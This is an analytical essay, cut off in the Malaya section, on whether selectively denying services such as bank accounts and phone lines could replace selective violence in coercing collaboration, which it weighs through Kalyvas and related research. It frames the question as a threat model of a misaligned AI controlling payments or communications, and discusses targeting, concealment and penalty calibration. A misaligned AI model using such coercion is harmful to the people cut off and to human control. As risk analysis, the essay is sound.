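# Can selective denial of services replace selective violence in producing collaboration?

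## How civil-war research explains collaboration, and what denial of services means

In research on civil wars and military occupations, collaboration means any act that helps an actor hold power, from obeying an order to informing on a neighbour, whatever the helper privately thinks. Armed groups get much of it through selective violence, which is physical force against particular people, targeted for what the group believes they did. Could an actor get the same help without physical force by selectively denying services, for example by freezing one person's bank account and cutting off another's phone while leaving their more cooperative neighbours alone?

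The question arises for artificial intelligence because a misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) might come to control payments or communications without having any soldiers. Such a system would have trouble finding helpers if people collaborate only with those who can use violence against them, but not if blocking their bank cards works about as well as violence.

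### Telling friend from enemy

The best-known account of why civilians collaborate is *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. It covers irregular war, which has no front lines. He begins in the chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I* with what he calls the identification problem, which is that fighters hide among civilians, who mostly do not point them out. An American officer in an Afghan village thought that two in ten residents wanted to kill him and that his job was to identify them. Governments suffer most from this problem because rebels are weaker and do most of the hiding. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents.

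An army also learns little by asking people which side they support. Kalyvas describes Hiep Hoa, a Vietnamese village where a farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local communist insurgents, the Vietcong, reported that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution. The village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists. Both reports could have been accurate about what people did. Kalyvas therefore sets attitudes aside and treats support as behaviour.

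That behaviour ranges from compliance, the weakest form, which means doing what the actor demands and no more, to active help, which means taking the initiative to inform, recruit or work for the actor. Armed groups want active help from a few people and compliance from everyone else. The Vietcong, for example, were content with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government held. Defection is the opposite of collaboration and means helping the rival or refusing the actor's demands, though Kalyvas mostly uses the word for helping the rival.

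### Why the choice of target matters

Selective violence punishes individuals for their own acts, while indiscriminate violence punishes people for their group or location, whatever they did. In March 1944, for example, the German command in Greece announced that it would answer sabotage by hanging three residents of the nearest village, unless someone arrested the saboteurs within forty-eight hours or the villagers could show that they had actively discouraged the attack. The logic is that the villagers presumably know something, and the threat gives them a reason to reveal it.

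Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire when a rival is present. A threat deters people only if obeying makes them safer, and a villager who may be hanged whether or not he obeys gains nothing by obeying. He may even be safer with the other side. In occupied Poland, members of the underground often had better identity papers than people who had stayed out of it, and an organisation that could hide them. Reprisals also make people angry enough to take risks, and some insurgents have ambushed soldiers close to a village to provoke reprisals. But Kalyvas calls the claim a conjecture. Nobody has a controlled comparison of how many people would have joined the rebels without the reprisals, and a few detailed studies found that indiscriminate violence worked better than its reputation suggests.

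*The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2004) argues that indiscriminate violence is common mainly because it takes fewer resources than selective violence, which requires names that are hard to get. Kalyvas expects most armed groups to switch to selective violence eventually, once they have seen the effects of indiscriminate violence. A reputation for accuracy can replace some of the accuracy itself, since a group that shoots isolated individuals more or less at random will still deter defection if the neighbours believe it had evidence.

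### Control before collaboration

Names come from local people, who are reluctant to talk to a side that cannot protect them afterwards. This is the core of Kalyvas's argument that control comes before collaboration. An actor has control of a place when it can exclude its rival and enforce its own rules there. Kalyvas grants that control and collaboration reinforce each other, and he separates them by following a district through time. Rebels take the district, by force or because people there like them, and collaboration with the rebels rises. The army then drives them out by purely military means, and collaboration with the army rises, even if the residents still prefer the rebels. If the army stays long enough, preferences may change as well. In a divided town in northern Spain that fell to the Nationalists, 302 people neglected their Easter duties in 1936, but only 58 did in 1937. Neglecting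 these duties was a rough sign of coolness towards the Nationalist cause. Fear explains much of the drop, but the next generation to hold power in the town was united and Nationalist.

Nicaragua comes close to a natural experiment. When the Sandinistas were rebels in the 1970s, they were based in the mountains, and people there helped them. After they became the government, they held the towns, and many of the same mountain districts supported the contra rebels against them.

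Kalyvas says that control comes mostly from military strength, often helped by terrain, and that rule "presupposes a constant and credible armed presence". An actor with no soldiers or police near enough to use force doesn't meet that condition, so whether it can produce collaboration by denying services depends on how much collaboration requires armed force. Kalyvas names seven ways that control leads to collaboration.

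Coercion is the simplest way that control produces collaboration. A side that holds a place can punish people there, and most of them would rather comply than risk punishment. As one Nicaraguan peasant put it, "Those with arms give the orders." Shielding means protecting people from the rival side, which might otherwise punish them for helping. Ukrainian villagers who might have worked with the German occupiers often had no garrison nearby, only an occasional patrol, so the partisans could reach them between patrols.

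"Mechanical ascription", a term Kalyvas takes from the anthropologist Joseba Zulaika, describes places where one side has dominated for so long that joining it seems natural. When the journalist Kevin Toolis asked the Doris family in Coalisland, Northern Ireland, why Tony had joined the IRA, the republican armed group, they could not make sense of the question. Credibility of rule has more to do with people's predictions. They like to side with the probable winner, and local control is often their best evidence of who that is. In Long An province during Vietnam's war against the French, peasants could see that the Vietminh rebels slept in the villages while the village councils slept in the army's outposts.

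Control also makes it possible to provide benefits. In the Mekong Delta, rents were lower where the Vietcong were stronger, and peasants living near main roads and military posts paid much more, though Kalyvas thinks that benefits come to matter less than violence as a war goes on. Control makes monitoring possible too. A German report of 1942 from the occupied Soviet Union credited reliable mayors and local policemen, who registered and screened all newcomers, with preventing new partisan bands. Control also reinforces itself, because a place acquires a reputation from whoever holds it. Guerrillas on the Philippine island of Leyte assumed that anyone living in the Japanese-garrisoned town of Tacloban was pro-Japanese, and some spoke of killing such people if they caught them. As a result, the townspeople came to fear the guerrillas.

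Kalyvas argues that violence matters more for making the other six routes to collaboration possible than for its direct effect. It is disputed whether those six routes need soldiers or whether soldiers were merely present in every case he studied.

### Tests and corrections

Informing is dangerous because the victim's family may denounce the informer to the other side. Kalyvas used this danger to predict where killing should happen. Guy Lancaster, in his review of the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, explains the prediction using five zones that range from total government control to total rebel control. Selective killing should be concentrated in the two zones where one side dominates but still faces a challenge. Few people defect under total control, so there is little to punish. Nobody dares to inform where the two sides are evenly matched, so civilians there should see little violence,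 even though it is the closest thing to a front line. Each side should use indiscriminate violence in places the enemy holds.

The main test covered sixty-one villages in two counties of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil war that began there under German occupation in 1943. The appendix *Coding Protocols* lists these villages and others elsewhere in Greece that Kalyvas used as a check. He relied on interviews and on records of postwar criminal trials from the whole eastern Peloponnese, which he found in an uncatalogued archive. In *Empirics II*, the chapter that reports the test, he judges the results "broadly supportive". The theory predicted more killing than occurred in some villages, perhaps because neighbours who had once spared each other went on doing so, and less than occurred in others, where people took revenge. Ethnic hatred does not seem to explain these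 errors. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas compared the Argolid with Almopia, an ethnically divided region in the north, and found less violence in Almopia. The conduct of the war explained the difference better than ethnicity did.

These tests examine where people get killed. The claim that collaboration follows control rests on less systematic evidence, a very large collection of historical cases that Kalyvas himself calls anecdotal.

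*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews how other researchers applied the model to other wars. American military data on Vietnamese hamlets fitted the model well, since the Vietcong killed selectively most often in hamlets they mostly, but not fully, controlled. The Colombian city of Barrancabermeja fitted less well. Gonzalo Vargas found that rebels there relied more on kidnapping and seizing assets than on killing. He also found that their paramilitary opponents got most of their intelligence from guerrilla defectors rather than civilians, and used violence to run protection rackets and enforce codes of conduct as well. In the West Bank and Gaza, Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel used selective violence mostly in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, because Israel was so much stronger and had good information there. That conflict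 also had more than two sides, as Fatah and Hamas were competing with each other.

Kalyvas accepts these corrections to the baseline model: denunciation by local civilians is not the only source of names, violence has uses besides deterring defection, a conflict can have more than two sides, and armed groups differ in the penalties they use. Two of the findings bear directly on an actor without soldiers, although the actor in both cases was well armed. The first is that taking someone's property can work as a penalty, though the baseline model included only killing. The second is that a powerful actor can learn who did what in places it does not hold.

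### The theory as a game

*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa 2025) reduces Kalyvas's argument to a small game, then joins it to James Fearon's theory of war as failed bargaining. An armed group controls a territory to a degree α, between 0 and 1. A disloyal civilian can defect, in which case the civilian gains r and the group loses s. The group learns of the defection and finds a suspect, who is the real defector with probability α because stronger control brings better information. It then kills or releases the suspect. Death is worth −1 to the defector. If the group kills an innocent person, it loses a further c and the defection still succeeds.

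Letting the suspect go costs the group s for certain. Killing costs it s + c, but only when it has the wrong person, which happens with probability 1 − α. So the group kills when (1 − α)(s + c) is less than s, or in other words when

α > c/(s + c).

A civilian who expects this weighs a probability α of dying against a probability 1 − α of getting away with r, and stays loyal only when

α > r/(1 + r).

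Suppose that r and s are both 0.5 and c is 0.1. When α is below one sixth, disloyal civilians defect and the group does nothing, because most of the people it killed would be the wrong ones. Between one sixth and one third, they defect and the group kills. Above one third, they do not defect, because the threat alone deters them. Killing therefore peaks at intermediate control, but defection does not, because disloyal civilians also defect under weak control.

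The bargaining half of the paper gives a reason to doubt the Greek evidence. Kalyvas treats control as given, largely by military strength and terrain. Kikuta and colleagues point out that armed groups also divide territory by open or tacit agreement; in African data for 2019 to 2023, 34 percent of transfers of territory involved no violence. A group will accept sharing a district if it expects selective killing to work there, but will fight for all of it if it expects to do better in battle. Shared districts are therefore disproportionately the ones where selective killing works, so simple regressions, including those in Kalyvas's 2006 book, overstate how much violence partial control causes by itself.

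### What selective denial is

Selective denial means withdrawing or withholding a service, account, permit or benefit from an individual because of that person's conduct. It targets people in the same way as selective violence, but the penalty is a loss instead of an injury.

A blanket cut-off is indiscriminate. If a government shuts down the mobile network across a rebellious province, its informers lose their signal along with everyone else, and nobody can get it back by cooperating. The nearest equivalent in Kalyvas's terms is indiscriminate violence, such as hanging three villagers for someone else's sabotage. Selective denial also differs from a reward, which leaves a person with more than he would otherwise have had. Paying an informer is a reward, while stopping the pension of a woman who refuses to inform is denial. The two are harder to distinguish when one actor controls the whole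 supply of a service, because it can withhold the service from everyone and present each exception as a favour.

Spain after its civil war is an early case close to that line. Kalyvas notes that people suspected of having been Republicans could find work only if local families of proven loyalty vouched for them. A job was a favour to whoever got it, but the pressure came from being excluded from work. The vouching also gave the regime information about individuals that it could not easily have gathered itself. Franco's government had police and prisons as well, so we cannot tell from this case what exclusion alone would have achieved.

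The main forms of denial differ in how much enforcement they need. A bank can freeze an account, blocking wages and rent payments, without anyone visiting the customer. Cutting off a phone line, internet access or a platform account works in much the same way, as does withholding pensions, rations or medical care. Refusing a permit is weaker on its own, because someone without permission to travel, trade or work can try anyway until a guard or an employer turns him away.

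Kikuta and colleagues consider only killing, but their algebra extends to a milder penalty. Suppose denial imposes a loss of d on its target, where d is less than 1. If the target can still help the rival, he still collects r. Defecting is then worth r − αd to him, and he stays loyal only when α is greater than r/d. With r at 0.5 and d at 0.75, the actor must pick out the right person more than two times in three, compared with one time in three for killing. If d is smaller than r, no degree of accuracy will keep him loyal. Denial that also stops the defection, say by cutting the phone that an informer was using, lowers the threshold to r/(r + d), or 0.4 with the same values. Mistakes should also harm the actor less, because denial can be reversed, as when a bank unfreezes an account.

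## The view that denial can replace violence

The case for denial starts from the theory of violence. Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, the first chapter of his book, writes that coercive violence shapes behaviour "by altering the expected value of particular actions". Killing an informer removes one informer, but its wider use is to frighten others who are thinking of informing. He adds in a footnote that justice systems everywhere follow the same logic. If he is right, people in a war zone respond to an expected loss that depends on their own conduct, and nothing in the argument so far requires that loss to be physical harm.

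Economists of crime go further and treat different kinds of loss as interchangeable. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. In his formula, as the legal reference site FindLaw gives it, any punishment is expressed as its "monetary equivalent". *Gary Becker's Imperialistic Blunders about Crime* (2014), a hostile post on the blog New Economic Perspectives, quotes Becker as writing of fines and prison terms that the "only difference is in the units of measurement".

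The claim that freezing accounts could produce the same collaboration as armed violence extends the work of Becker and Kalyvas, neither of whom proposes doing without force. Becker was writing about states with police and courts, and Kalyvas limits his book to physical violence, mainly killing.

Research on crime gives this view some support. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. That favours denial, since a moderate penalty that is nearly always imposed might deter more than a severe one that rarely is. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, also puts certainty first, but he means perceived certainty. He is much less impressed with deterrence as a whole, which he describes as "a costly mechanism to achieve minor gains in compliance" when other approaches work at least as well for less. The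 support is also limited because "apprehension" normally means arrest, so the certainty in this research came from police.

### A worked example

The following inequality is only an illustration, and none of these authors uses it. A person cooperates with an actor when

(p − q)L + b > g + rK.

Here p is the chance that the actor punishes someone who defects, and q is the chance that it mistakenly punishes someone who cooperates. L is the loss from punishment, b is the reward for cooperating and g is the gain from defecting. A rival takes reprisals against cooperators with probability r, and K is the victim's loss from a reprisal. Cooperating is worth b − qL − rK and defecting is worth g − pL. Comparing the two and rearranging gives the inequality.

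The difference p − q measures accuracy. Under indiscriminate violence, p and q are almost equal, so L hardly matters however large it is. In the economist Ivan Png's 1986 model, as *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* explains, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence exactly as much as failing to punish the guilty. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people behave that way. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) found that the two errors did equal damage to cooperation in a game where players contributed to a common fund. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found that punishing the innocent did more damage in games where players could steal from each other.

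Suppose that the actor punishes 60 percent of defectors and 5 percent of cooperators, that losing access to services costs a person twelve months' income, that defecting is worth three months' income, and that there is no reward. With no rival, the left side is 0.55 × 12 = 6.6 and the right side is 3, so denial is more than enough.

If a rival also attacks one cooperator in twenty, and the harm is valued at 200 months' income, the right side rises to 3 + 10 = 13 and denial fails. Kalyvas gives an example of the harm K can represent. In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout and returned home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

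With these numbers, denial fails if the chance of reprisal is above 1.8 percent, so the rival doesn't need to be very effective. The actor could respond by roughly doubling the loss, to nearly 24 months' income, or by paying each cooperator more than 6.4 months' income. But the rival would make little difference to an actor that could kill defectors, because the left side is 110 if death also counts as a loss of 200 months' income.

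Finally, denial can also fail without a rival if the person finds an outside supplier, such as a cousin with a bank account or a foreign phone network. If that cuts the loss to four months' income, the left side is 2.2, which is less than 3. Denial works only if the loss exceeds about five and a half months' income. Estimating how often people can find a substitute requires evidence.

The inequality oversimplifies in at least two ways. It treats p as fixed, although Becker expected that offenders with more to lose would spend more on lawyers, planning and bribes to avoid conviction. It also treats g as fixed, although unfair punishment can make defection attractive for its own sake. A Guatemalan peasant whom Kalyvas quotes said of such persecution that "it wasn't fear but anger". Mistakes may therefore hurt the actor by raising both q and g.

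### Seeing users and shutting them out

An army gets a high p from informers and a high L from its weapons. An actor without soldiers needs other sources of both, and the best-developed account of how it might find them comes from international finance. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) argues that states can coerce others by controlling the hubs of global networks, the few points through which most traffic passes.

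They think such hubs arise without anyone planning them as weapons. New members of a network tend to connect to members who already have many connections, and many services become more useful as more people join. Once a hub exists, members lose out by leaving unless everybody leaves together, which is why people stayed on Facebook when competitors offered more privacy. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions, sent its first message in 1977, when it had about 500 member firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

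A hub gives whoever controls it two kinds of power. The first is the power to learn what users are doing, because they can hardly avoid the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The second, the chokepoint effect, is the power to exclude users from the network or penalise them for using it. In the inequality, the panopticon effect raises p and may lower q, while the chokepoint effect raises L.

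The best argument for denial is that a payments company has its own records of who sent money to whom, so it does not need a neighbour to tell it. It may therefore not need the control that, in Kalyvas's account, armies must have before people will inform. However, payment records may not reveal loyalty.

Farrell and Newman limit their argument to states that have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let them use it. As long as they agreed, the United States and its allies could watch users of financial messaging and exclude them. On the internet, the United States could gather information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off. The theory also does not cover ordinary commodity markets, which have many suppliers and no network that buyers must share.

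Farrell and Newman write about states that put pressure on other states and on companies. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition could cover a company, or an AI system running one, but applying it to individual users as targets is still an extension. It is unclear whether individuals are easier targets than states. When Britain dominated the world's submarine cables before the First World War, Germany tried to develop wireless as an alternative. No private person could do that, but someone who is denied a service can borrow a friend's phone to reach it.

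### Who stays silent

Monitoring and excluding people is useful only if they change their behaviour in response. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models that response for an authority that could be a government, an employer or a social media platform. The model treats punishment only as a loss to the person punished, so it could be a suspended account as easily as a prison sentence.

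Each person would like to express some level of dissent between 0 and 1, and decides how much to show. The authority has a tolerance, τ, and punishes any dissent it observes above that level with severity ψ. Its surveillance, ν, is the chance that it would notice even the faintest dissent. Louder dissent is easier to notice, so the authority notices an act of size a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a. Each person also has a boldness, β, which is how much they care about acting as they wish compared with avoiding punishment.

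Suppose first that the authority punishes every offence equally. People whose desired dissent is below τ do as they like. Above that level, most people censor themselves and express exactly as much as the authority tolerates. But a sufficiently bold person defies the authority once their desired dissent exceeds

(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ).

If tolerance is 0.2, surveillance 0.5, severity 1 and boldness 2, the threshold is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. People who want to express between 0.2 and 0.6 keep quiet about anything above 0.2, and those who want to express more than 0.6 speak out and accept the risk. If boldness falls to 1, the threshold rises to 1.4, which is off the scale, so nobody speaks out.

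In this example, perfect surveillance raises the bolder group's threshold only from 0.6 to 0.7, whereas raising severity from 1 to 1.6 silences the whole group. The loudest dissenters were already visible, so watching more closely adds little to their risk. This seems to conflict with Nagin's emphasis on certainty, but his conclusion concerns crime, which people usually try to hide. Secretly helping a rival is more like crime than like public protest in that respect.

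Daymude and colleagues illustrate the model with several real cases. For example, when news of American online surveillance broke in June 2013, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell immediately, although the penalties for reading them had not changed. The case fits the model, but the government conducting the surveillance had police and prisons.

They also simulate an authority that does not know how bold its 100,000 subjects are and has to learn by trial and error. It changes one setting at a time and keeps the changes that lower its costs, which include the cost of punishing people. In one run, almost everyone dissents at first and punishing them all would cost too much, so the authority loosens its rules until it tolerates everything by about round 250. It then tightens the rules a little at a time, people dissent less to stay within them, and by round 5,000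 almost no dissent remains. But if people are bold enough on average and moderately inclined to dissent, the authority almost never ends up suppressing dissent and instead tolerates nearly everything.

Early defiance therefore protects people because punishing them takes a lot of resources. If denial lets a ruler punish people with few resources, it presumably weakens that protection, although the published runs do not vary the resources needed for punishment separately. The model also has no rival to protect dissenters or attack the obedient, so it matches the version of the inequality where denial works most easily. The model explains silence, which is a form of compliance, but nobody in it informs on anyone.

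### The claimed advantages over violence

The most straightforward advantage of denial is that it takes fewer resources than selective violence. Violence is resource-intensive largely because the names of targets are hard to get, and a network operator may already have much of that information. Excluding another person then requires a database change rather than the patrol needed to kill someone.

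Automation also removes the difficulty of finding people willing to commit violence. In Guatemala, members of an army-organised militia were reluctant to kill their first victims, so an officer made them choose the executioners by lot. Some soon began to volunteer. Automated denial requires no such initiation, and software can apply a rule to a million accounts overnight, even if the rule is a bad one. Automation therefore makes denial easier, but not necessarily more accurate.

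Denial can also be adjusted more finely than killing. An operator can lower a spending limit or suspend a permit for a week, and could in principle choose the penalty that each person would mind most. But people have little reason to be honest about how much a punishment hurts them, as Galle and Mungan point out in *Predictable Punishments*. They note that "big data" methods promise to supply this information, perhaps by reducing privacy, though they prefer rules that work with limited information. An operator that held someone's bank records would know at least whether that person had savings.

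It is doubtful that fine grading produces more obedience. Daymude and colleagues also consider punishment in proportion to the offence. With the numbers used above and a boldness of 2, equal punishment silences everyone who wants to express dissent between 0.2 and 0.6. Proportional punishment with the same severity setting silences nobody, because small offences bring only small penalties. Tripling the severity makes even the most determined dissenters limit themselves to about 0.27, but nobody who wanted to express more than the tolerated level of 0.2 goes all the way down to it. Fine grading seems better suited to moderating bold people than to getting complete obedience, and even moderating them requires a heavy maximum penalty.

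The last advantage is that denial should create fewer martyrs. Royalist rebels in revolutionary western France left the mutilated bodies of informers near republican towns, with tags naming the informer and the people whose deaths the killing avenged. Such displays frighten people but also give them someone to mourn and a reason for revenge. Freezing a person's account leaves no body to mourn, and the bank can blame the freeze on a routine check.

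*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a regime might value that discretion. In its model, the public does not know whether activists have organised, and open repression reveals that they have. A regime that can hide repression more easily therefore represses more in total, while visible repression may fall. Records from Brazil's truth commission fit this pattern, since hidden and open repression under the military regime tended to move in opposite directions.

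However, a penalty deters people only if they know about it. Titova and colleagues avoid this problem because the activists in their model know what to expect and only the wider public does not. Denial could work the same way if the operator warned people privately. But if the operator freezes an account under a pretext, others who hear about it will not know what the owner did to prompt it. People could then perceive almost no difference between p and q even if the real difference is large, and if Tyler is right, the perceived difference is the one that matters.

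### Does reversibility strengthen the threat?

An actor can reverse detention as well as denial, by releasing the detainee. Kalyvas counts detention as violence, so reversibility distinguishes denial from killing but not from all violence.

Being able to undo mistakes may encourage the actor to act on weaker evidence, which is likely to raise q along with p. The more important advantage of reversibility is that the target still has something to gain by giving in. Kalyvas notes that coercion fails if it merely destroys the person whose compliance the actor wants, and he quotes Frank Kitson, a British officer who fought the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya: "You can't get much information out of a corpse." A person with a frozen account can still provide information and has a reason to do so. Farrell and Newman cite a June 2018 news report that the president of EN+, a Russian energy and metals group,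 stepped down to try to win a waiver from American sanctions.

But a penalty that ends as soon as the target gives in is also a smaller penalty. The worked example assumed that the person would stay cut off for a year and lose twelve months' income. Suppose instead that the actor restores access after one month to anyone who apologises. The expected loss falls from 6.6 months' income to 0.55, while a defector still keeps the three months' income from selling the rival a secret. People would then do better to defect and apologise afterwards. To prevent that, the actor would have to keep defectors cut off for at least five and a half months, even if they apologised sooner.

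The result is different if the gain arrives gradually. If the person earns the same three months' income by working for the rival for a year, they gain a quarter of a month's income each month. Once the actor cuts them off, each further month of defection gains them that quarter but loses them the equivalent of a full month's income, so they stop. Reversible denial is therefore better at ending continuing conduct, such as a strike or a job with the rival, than at preventing a single act with an immediate gain, as passing a name or location to the other side usually is.

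The promise to restore access also has to be believable. Being able to switch access off and on easily makes the threat easier to carry out, but it also makes the promise of safety easier to break. Farrell and Newman open their article with the American decision in May 2018 to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimpose sanctions, many of them on foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. After such a reversal, anyone asked to make concessions in return for relief has reason to wonder how long it will last. This doubt raises q in the inequality, because people who cooperate expect to lose access anyway. With a loss of twelve months' income and no rival, denial stops working once q reaches 0.35.

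## The view that denial works only with force behind it

One argument that denial needs force behind it is that, in a war, a rival's reprisals against cooperators may outweigh anything a supplier of services can offer or withhold. In the worked example, denial stopped working once a rival attacked one cooperator in twenty. Another argument is practical, since somebody has to enforce a cut-off and guard the equipment that makes it possible.

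### Why benefits lose out to violence

In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas argues that once a war is under way, "the provision of benefits loses out gradually to the effective use of violence". People who want to survive give less help to the side they prefer and more to the side they fear. After a Vietcong mortar attack on one village failed, the local police chief thought that the attackers could not have done worse. The villagers now had a strong reason to dislike the Vietcong and no new reason to fear them.

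One explanation, from the political scientists David Mason and Dale Krane, is that few benefits are large enough to make up for a high risk of reprisals. Kalyvas cites this argument, but his own explanation is that war ruins local economies and leaves less to hand out. In the Mekong Delta, insecurity drove out wealthier peasants, whose land the Vietcong could then give to the poor, but it also made that land dangerous and unprofitable to farm. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, and later often resorted to a draft.

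Scarcity also limits denial, because an actor can only withhold what people would otherwise have. If the power fails most days anyway, threatening to disconnect a household puts little pressure on it. But scarcity can strengthen the threat when the actor controls the last source of something essential.

### Enforcing a cut-off and guarding the equipment

Someone whose account is frozen can still take wages in cash or move in with a cousin. Stopping this requires searching people, seizing goods and punishing anyone who helps, and a search works only if the searcher can overpower someone who refuses.

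The actor could instead threaten to cut off the helpers too. That might work while most people still depended on the actor to get by. But each new cut-off leaves more people with little to lose and good reason to trade with one another.

People who lose a benefit may also fight to get it back. Turkey paid the 95,000 members of a militia in its Kurdish areas $115 a month each. Kalyvas cites a news report from 2000 that Turkish officials and foreign diplomats worried that some of the men might take their weapons into the hills if the salaries stopped. Most people who lose a service are unarmed, but even an unarmed crowd could occupy an unguarded substation. An actor without guards could respond only by cutting off more people, and might be unable to do that if the crowd controlled the switches.

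Guarding equipment takes a lot of manpower even for an army. According to a US Marine commander quoted by Kalyvas, insurgents in Iraq gained control of cities such as Ramadi and Samarra largely by default, because the Americans had too few troops and were concentrating on other tasks, including protecting the new government and critical infrastructure. An actor that rules through infrastructure would have even more reason to protect it.

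### Trading services for information

Services sometimes help an army win cooperation. The main theory of how this happens is the information-centred model, which Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter developed as a formal game. *The Empiricists' Insurgency* (Berman and Matanock, 2015) reviews the model and the studies that test it.

The game has three kinds of player. Rebels decide how much to attack. The government decides how hard to pursue them and how much to spend on services such as clinics, roads and courts. Civilians see some of what the rebels are doing, such as laying a roadside bomb, and decide whether to report it. Good services give civilians a reason to want the government in charge of their neighbourhood, and reporting the rebels makes that more likely. As reports increase, more attacks fail, so the rebels attempt fewer.

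The basic model assumes that civilians can report anonymously and that neither side deliberately targets them. A simple calculation, which is not part of the published model, shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose one report raises the chance of government control by two percentage points, and government services are worth twelve months' income to the household that makes it. The report is then worth 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 months' income to the household. If a reprisal would be as bad as losing 200 months' income, as in the earlier example, the household should stay silent when the chance of a reprisal is above 0.12 percent, or about one in 830. If nobody can trace the report, even a small benefit is enough reason to make it.

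Berman and Matanock accept that people will report less when the rebels can identify them, but they expect some to report anyway, since a tip can be very valuable where information is scarce. They also cite Shapiro and Nils Weidmann, who found that rebel violence in Iraq fell as mobile phone coverage spread. That fits the model, because phoning a tip line is safer than walking up to a soldier. But the evidence is indirect, and the fall in violence does not show how many people called.

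Anonymity makes selective denial difficult. A government that does not know who called cannot spare the caller's household when it cuts off the neighbours. If it does know, sparing the household may reveal the caller to the rebels. Berman and Matanock point out that individual payments identify supporters, so a government that relies on anonymous help may do better to reward the whole neighbourhood. Selective denial should identify supporters too. When most of a street has no power, a lit window suggests that someone inside has cooperated. A working bank account is less conspicuous, although neighbours may notice who can still pay for things.

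Reports are also worth less to an actor without soldiers. In the model, a government gains from learning where the rebels are because it is strong enough to capture or kill them. An actor without force could use the same report only to deny services to another person, which might not matter much to a fighter who lives in the hills and has no bank account.

### What aid did to violence

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), which gave American military units in Iraq and Afghanistan money for local projects. Berman, Shapiro and Felter compared this spending with violence in Iraqi districts. They estimated that each dollar spent per resident prevented 1.6 violent incidents per 100,000 people over half a year, according to Berman and Matanock. Incidents averaged 59 per 100,000 in the worst period, so preventing them all at that rate would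 have cost about $37 per resident.

Projects with budgets under $50,000 reduced violence about five times as much per dollar as larger ones. The model predicts this because small projects are easier to plan with residents and easier to withdraw if residents stop cooperating. Threatening to withdraw a project is a form of denial, but it affects a community instead of an individual. Researchers have seldom been able to observe directly whether projects depended on cooperation, but survey evidence suggests that American units in Afghanistan did set this condition.

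The same research group then examined whether these effects depended on troops. They looked at small CERP projects, large CERP projects and a programme run by USAID, the American civilian aid agency. All three reduced violence more in districts with more troops, and none had a statistically detectable effect in districts without troops. This is the most direct evidence that services need force behind them. It is weaker than experimental evidence because commanders chose where to send soldiers, and the districts without troops may have differed in other ways. The projects may also have had effects in those districts that the analysis did not detect.

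Force did not guarantee success either. The vast majority of the $32 billion in American reconstruction spending that the researchers tracked in Iraq did not reduce violence in the district where it was spent. People doing reconstruction work made up about 11 percent of American casualties in the war.

Elsewhere, aid attracted attacks. Benjamin Crost and colleagues found that violence rose in Philippine villages after people learned that a World Bank development project was coming. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian studied changes in American food aid that came from the size of the American wheat harvest rather than from events in the countries receiving it. They found that extra food aid increased political violence in countries already suffering civil conflict. Berman and Matanock suggest that armed groups fight over resources they can tax or steal, including those of an unprotected project.

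Cash payments to individuals had the opposite effect. In an experiment in Philippine villages, Crost and colleagues found that conditional cash transfers reduced violent incidents and the insurgents' influence. They suggest that rebels find it hard to extort money from so many people, and that recipients thought the payments depended on cooperation. Of these programmes, this one is the closest to selective denial, because a government can stop one person's payments without affecting anyone else's. But the experiment varied only the payments, and the Philippine army was fighting the insurgents throughout.

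One experiment in Afghanistan counts against the claim that services always need extra troops. Andrew Beath and colleagues found that providing services made people feel more secure, apparently without additional forces. Berman and Matanock give this result little weight because it measures perceptions and comes from relatively safe parts of the country. The location is a fair reason to doubt that the result would hold in a war zone, but the result also suggests that services may need less protection where there is less fighting.

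Berman and Matanock conclude that aid can reduce violence when projects are small and secure, development experts advise on them, and residents believe the aid depends on their cooperation. They add that nobody has shown all of these conditions to be necessary. The evidence therefore supports the claim that force makes services more effective, but it does not prove that services are useless without it.

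### Food control in Malaya

Aid programmes mostly add something to people's lives, so a better historical test of taking something away is the Malayan Emergency of 1948 to 1960. The British colonial government, and after 1957 an independent Malaya, fought communist guerrillas who were based in the jungle and got much of their food from Chinese farmers living along its edge. Sunderland (1964) recounts in *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* that the government moved half a million of these people and strictly controlled food to separate them from the guerrillas.

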